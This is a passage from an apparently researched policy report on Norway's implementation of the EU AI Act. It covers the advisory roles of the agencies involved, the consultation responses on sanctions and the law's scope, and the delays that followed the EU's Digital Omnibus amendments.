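The start-up might want to check whether its tool treats applicants differently by ethnic origin, and it may need data on their ethnic origin to do so. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only exceptionally and with strict safeguards, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). In doing their jobs, Nkom might urge the company to test thoroughly, while Datatilsynet might think it could manage with less data.

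The ministry anticipated such problems and in June 2025 told the three agencies to work out where their advisory roles begin and end, with Nkom leading the work. They signed a cooperation agreement that August and delivered a joint recommendation on guidance in the autumn. They also have a joint working group, and KI-Norge has its own guidance team. The aim is for organisations to have one place to go for guidance, however many agencies are involved.

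These arrangements should prevent many unclear answers, but they are less effective when the agencies disagree. Nkom cannot overrule Datatilsynet on data protection, because Datatilsynet is independent, and KI-Norge cannot overrule either of them. The sandbox is the best place to resolve such conflicts, because all three agencies work on the same project there and can discover disagreements before the company has built its product.

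The sandbox also partly solves the problem that an adviser's guidance does not bind the supervisor. Participants who follow the guidance in good faith cannot be fined for doing so, even if it turns out to be wrong, but companies that have only read a guide on the portal have no such protection. But Article 57 refers to guidance from "national competent authorities". Nkom will clearly be one, but Digdir has no supervisory role, so the Norwegian law should specify whether advice from KI-Norge's own staff counts.

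Advice from Nkom carries extra weight outside the sandbox too, since an authority would find it awkward to punish a company for doing what it had recommended. But this helps only in the fields Nkom supervises. The cooperation agreement has three parties, but many sector authorities will also supervise AI. A start-up making a diagnostic tool could get consistent advice from all three parties and then be supervised by the Norwegian Medical Products Agency, which has not signed the agreement. The Commission's rules say other authorities should join sandbox projects in their fields where appropriate, but for everyday guidance, Nkom will have to get the sector authorities to agree.

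Companies also worry that guidance could turn into extra requirements. TEK Norge wants the government to state that Norwegian examples and templates clarify the EU's criteria without adding to them. That seems reasonable, since small companies in particular may treat a template from the authorities as compulsory.

### The 2027 budget and the new strategy

The government's autumn plans for 2027 have not visibly changed KI-Norge's task. Digi.no's *Her er lekkasjene* (2026) reports that the government wants to spend just over NOK 120 million on AI measures, including safety work and a public chatbot for health services, but does not mention KI-Norge among the recipients. TEK Norge called the sum puny compared with the government's ambitions (Jørgenrud, *Tek Norge om statsbudsjettet*, 2026).

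The tone of the budget has moved closer to KI-Norge's mandate. The year before, the government wanted digitalisation, AI and robots to replace more labour. It now wants to introduce AI responsibly and in a way that creates value, according to Rognsvåg (2026) in *Regjeringen tar til orde for «ansvarlege» KI-kutt i staten*. The prime minister and Torgeir Micaelsen, who succeeded Tung as digitalisation minister, also met employers and unions to sign a declaration of intent on the responsible use of AI at work.

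The government is also working on a new strategy for AI safety. Urke (2026) reported on it in October in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*, along with researchers' warnings about AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. KI-Norge would need different experts to deal with these threats than to answer a municipality's questions about chatbots. Unless the strategy gives KI-Norge that job, its main task will still be to help ordinary organisations use AI.

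## What did the consultations raise, and why is the law late?

The 2025 consultation mostly concerned the choices the AI Act leaves to each country, such as whether to fine public bodies and whether to make breaches a crime. Industry, unions, public agencies and human rights bodies broadly backed the law but disagreed about how strict it should be. The law is late mainly because the European Commission proposed changing the AI Act seven weeks after the consultation closed, and because the Act is still not part of the EEA Agreement.

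### What the ministry asked

The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance published its draft on 30 June 2025 and took comments until 30 September. It particularly wanted answers to eight questions, which Nkom (2025) listed in its reply. Two were about who should supervise AI and how independent the supervisors would be. Four were about sanctions, one about the law's reach over the continental shelf, and one about the terms in the Norwegian translation. The ministry also asked whether Norway should ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

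The draft also gave the government broad powers to add detailed rules by regulation, without a new vote in the Storting. Nav, the welfare service, supported this in its *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), because the government could make the rules more specific as it gained experience with the AI Act. The drawback is that the Storting has less say over the details. But the EU has since amended the Act, before most of its high-risk rules took effect, and this strengthens Nav's case for flexibility.

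### Fining public bodies

The AI Act lets each country decide whether, and how far, its authorities can fine public bodies. The ministry proposed allowing such fines but capping them at fixed amounts, according to the reply from the Norwegian Medical Association (Legeforeningen). The Act allows fines on companies to be calculated from turnover, but the ministry would not do this for public bodies. It also asked whether authorities needed special criteria for setting the size of the fines.

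Nkom agreed that public bodies should face fines. It argued that their breaches can seriously harm people's fundamental rights, and that public and private organisations should be treated alike. The national human rights institution, NIM, was also positive in its *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), as was Tekna (2025), a union for graduates in science and technology.

One objection to fining public bodies is that a fine on a state agency mostly moves money within the state budget. A municipality would lose the money, but its residents would bear the cost. Even so, exempting the public sector would be hard to justify, because a bad AI system can do some of the most damage in welfare, schools and health care. People who distrust the welfare service's software cannot switch to another provider, as they usually can with a bank.

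Legeforeningen wanted the law to specify which organisations count as public, and compared the wording of the English, Danish and Swedish versions of the Act. The distinction matters in Norwegian health care because many family doctors run private practices under contract with a municipality. If the law treated such a practice as a company, its maximum fine could depend on its turnover, while the maximum for a municipal clinic would be fixed.

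### Time limits, daily fines and prison

The ministry asked whether the right to impose a fine should expire, and if so, when. Nkom said a time limit would protect companies from penalties for old mistakes and give the authorities a reason to act promptly. But it also said some breaches can cause serious and irreversible harm, which could justify no time limit for them. Nkom asked the ministry to coordinate any limit with other digital legislation and did not propose a number of years.

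Tekna wanted a long time limit, while the lawyers' association, Juristforbundet, suggested five years in *Juss og rettssikkerhet. Fra regulering til etterlevelse*. Five years would fit Nkom's wish for coordination, since the Norwegian Personal Data Act already uses that limit. The same recruitment tool could easily break both that act and the AI law, and different time limits would complicate the case.

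The draft also provided for coercive fines, which grow until the recipient complies with an order. Nkom considered these especially useful when there is a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or when a company has shown that it will not or cannot comply otherwise. An ordinary fine punishes a past breach, so it may do little to get a dangerous system switched off.

The replies differed most on criminal penalties. The ministry did not want any in the law, and NIM agreed. Juristforbundet also opposed creating new offences for now, but Tekna wanted the ministry to consider punishment for gross breaches.

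Nkom asked for further study of criminal liability. It argued that such liability can reach the individuals who make the decisions, so that responsibility does not disappear inside a large company. The threat of prison may also affect an executive more than a large fine on the company would, but it could make companies too cautious about developing useful technology.

The ministry's position seems a reasonable starting point. The Penal Code already applies when someone uses AI to commit an existing crime, so new offences would mainly matter for conduct that only the AI Act prohibits. An example might be an executive knowingly selling emotion-recognition software for use on employees. The law would need to define such an offence precisely, and Norway has not yet tested whether fines are enough.

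Large administrative fines need safeguards too, because the agency that investigates a company can also penalise it. Juristforbundet made legally sound sanctions one of the main demands in its reply, according to its summary, *Fra forordning til etterlevelse*.

The ministry and Nkom both thought that no ministry should hear appeals, in order to protect the supervisors' independence. One option was to use a planned appeals board for electronic communications. The consumer council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), insisted that both the supervisor and the appeals body be independent. Without an independent appeals body, if Nkom fined Digdir over one of its digital services, the ministry responsible for both agencies would have to decide which of them was right.

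### Oil platforms, Svalbard and fortresses

Much of Norway's oil industry operates on its continental shelf, the seabed beyond its territorial waters. Nkom pointed out that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives Norway sovereign rights to explore and exploit natural resources there, but not full sovereignty. Norwegian laws therefore apply on the shelf only if the Storting extends them to it, as it has done with the Petroleum Act.

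Unless the law extends to the continental shelf, an offshore operator could use a high-risk system without meeting the requirements that apply on land. Nkom called this a legal vacuum. It assumed that the law should cover the shelf but wanted the ministry to examine the question more closely. Tekna wanted the law to also cover Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic that lies outside the EEA Agreement.

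The boundary between civilian and military use is also unclear in places. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Norwegian Defence Estates Agency (FB, 2025) noted that even temporary use for civilian purposes brings a system under the Act. The agency's core work is closely tied to defence, but it also holds seminars and teaches history at Norway's old fortresses, and some of its technical support serves both civilian and security purposes. It asked the ministry to clarify whether the exemption covers these activities.

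The answer matters little for a guide app at a fortress, which would hardly be high-risk. It could matter more for a face-recognition system that controls entry to both a military office and a museum. The agency could use separate systems, but it would need to know the answer before buying one.

The Norwegian translation used *meldt organ* for "notified body", an organisation that assesses products before sale. Nkom preferred *teknisk kontrollorgan*, which Norwegian product law already uses. Otherwise, a lift manufacturer that adds AI to its products would encounter two names for the same kind of organisation. Nkom also wanted established terms for "notifying authority" and "authorised representative".

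### How much can Norway add?

Some organisations wanted Norway to go further than the AI Act. Forbrukerrådet asked for a general ban on remote biometric identification, which includes software that recognises passers-by from their faces, and was especially concerned about commercial use. The Act bans only real-time identification in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions for purposes such as fighting terrorism. A shop recognising customers would therefore not fall under the ban, though it would face high-risk requirements and data protection law. Forbrukerrådet based its proposal on Article 5(5), which lets countries adopt stricter rules.

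Tekna wanted employers to involve union representatives before introducing high-risk AI. It also wanted a ban on AI-based surveillance and emotion recognition at work. The AI Act already bans emotion recognition in workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons, but it does not ban all AI-based monitoring. Article 2 allows countries to give workers better protection than the Act does, so Norway could go further here too.

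Legal researchers at the University of Oslo (2025) criticised the ministry for not making clear how much national discretion the Act leaves. They gave the example of Italy, which passed its own AI law in September 2025, with national rules alongside those of the EU. Respondents could not easily propose Norwegian additions without knowing which ones the Act permits.

The technology industry was more concerned about too many rules. TEK Norge supported the law's aim of combining responsible use with innovation and competitiveness, but it did not want Norwegian guidance to create extra requirements. While a ban on face recognition in shops would affect relatively few companies, extra documentation requirements would burden almost every Norwegian developer of high-risk systems and put them at a disadvantage against Swedish competitors. The Act also limits such additions, because it sets common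 product requirements for the single market.

The equality ombud, LDO, called the law major progress but worried about its heavy reliance on companies checking and certifying themselves. It singled out Article 6(3), which lets a provider conclude that a system in a sensitive field is not high-risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow preparatory task. The ombud feared that providers would use this provision to avoid the strict rules. However, a system that profiles people in one of these fields always counts as high-risk. A provider therefore could not exempt a tool that ranks job applicants by their personal qualities, but might try to exempt a simpler sorting tool.

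The Council of Europe's convention could fill another gap, because it applies to police and courts, where much of the AI Act may fall outside the EEA Agreement. It requires states to ensure that AI activities are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Norway signed it in September 2024 but would be bound by it only after ratification. NIM supported both the new law and ratification. The Oslo researchers thought the ministry had not assessed the convention well enough, including how it relates to the AI Act. The convention's duties are much more general than the Act's, so ratification alone would not give police a detailed set of rules.

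### The plan for August 2026

According to a Storting committee report from the 2023–24 session, the government's working group on the AI Act aimed for the rules to take effect in Norway at the same time as in the EU. In March 2025 the government promised a draft law before the summer, and it kept that promise. The law firm Simonsen Vogt Wiig wrote in *Norway's new AI Act* that the Norwegian law would take effect in summer 2026, alongside the EU's rules.

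After the consultation closed, the ministry had less than a year to assess the replies, write a bill and get it through the Storting, while also negotiating with the EU. In September 2025, Norsk Presseforbund and the editors', journalists' and media companies' associations replied jointly in *Høring* (2025). They supported common European rules and thought Norway was already behind.

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation to amend the AI Act. The Commission had held several consultations on what made the Act difficult to implement, according to the proposal published by the Council of the EU. The EU adopted the amendments on 8 July 2026, and they entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

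A Norwegian bill in spring 2026 would therefore have been based on a text the EU was still negotiating. EU members faced the same uncertainty, but Norway would also have had to take the amendments through the EEA procedure. Waiting spared the Storting from passing a law it might have had to revise almost at once.

The Omnibus explains only part of the delay. The EU's first bans took effect in February 2025, and the Commission did not propose postponing them. In August 2026 Digi.no reported, citing the Storting's EU news service, that the date for incorporating the Act into the EEA Agreement was still unclear. Even without the Omnibus, Norway would probably have missed the original date.

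### What the Omnibus changed

The new dates matter most for Norway. According to the Portuguese law firm VdA, the requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment and education now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as lifts and medical equipment from 2 August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively. If the Storting passes the law in 2027, Norway could still have it in place before the EU's high-risk requirements begin.

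The EU postponed these rules because preparations had fallen behind. Teige reports that the Norwegian ministry's consultation paper mentions common technical standards, guidance on compliance and arrangements for national supervision, all of which took longer than expected. The standards are meant to turn broad requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, into something a developer can test. Without them, a small company would have had to work out for itself what was good enough.

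The delay also disadvantages the people the rules are meant to protect. Employers and other deployers will have to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists this right to be told among those affected by the amendments, and job applicants in the EU will now have to wait until December 2027 for it.

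The Baltic law firm Cobalt stresses that the EU did not postpone most of the transparency rules. But providers with systems already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. The Omnibus also added a ninth ban, on abusive sexual images, which applies from the same date.

Other amendments simplify administration and give smaller companies more support, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS describes the wider package as an attempt to make the EU more competitive by reducing the administrative burden. That should appeal to Norway, where many companies that need help with AI are small. But a Norwegian company that sells only in Norway won't benefit from the simpler duties until they apply to it.

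### The second consultation

Tung said in August 2026 that the government would consult on the EU's amendments that autumn. By mid-September, Torgeir Micaelsen had taken over as minister. In *Norge trenger en ny KI-strategi*, the commentator Haraldsen (2026) argued that the new minister should begin by writing an entirely new AI strategy that balances Norway's dependence on foreign technology companies against its wish for more freedom of action. The AI law can do little about that dependence because it regulates foreign products but doesn't create Norwegian alternatives.

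Micaelsen opened the consultation on 30 October. Teige reports that, according to the minister, the amendments will help businesses develop and use AI safely, with simpler requirements and more opportunities to test new products. The first consultation dealt largely with Norway's own choices, such as fines on public bodies. The second brings the EU's postponed requirements into the preparation of the same law.

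Norwegian consultations normally last three months, so replies could arrive until the end of January 2027. The ministry would then have only a few months to assess them and finish a bill by spring.

| Date | In the EU | In Norway |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | DFØ recommends how to organise supervision |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply | No corresponding law |
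| 26 March 2025 | | The government chooses Nkom and announces KI-Norge |
| 30 June to 30 September 2025 | | First consultation on the Norwegian AI Act |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI | |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force | |
| August 2026 | Transparency rules apply; most high-risk rules were originally due | Planned start of the Norwegian law, missed |
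| 30 October 2026 | | Second consultation opens, on the EU's amendments |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban applies; the extra time for marking AI content ends | No corresponding law |
| Spring 2027 | | Planned bill to the Storting |
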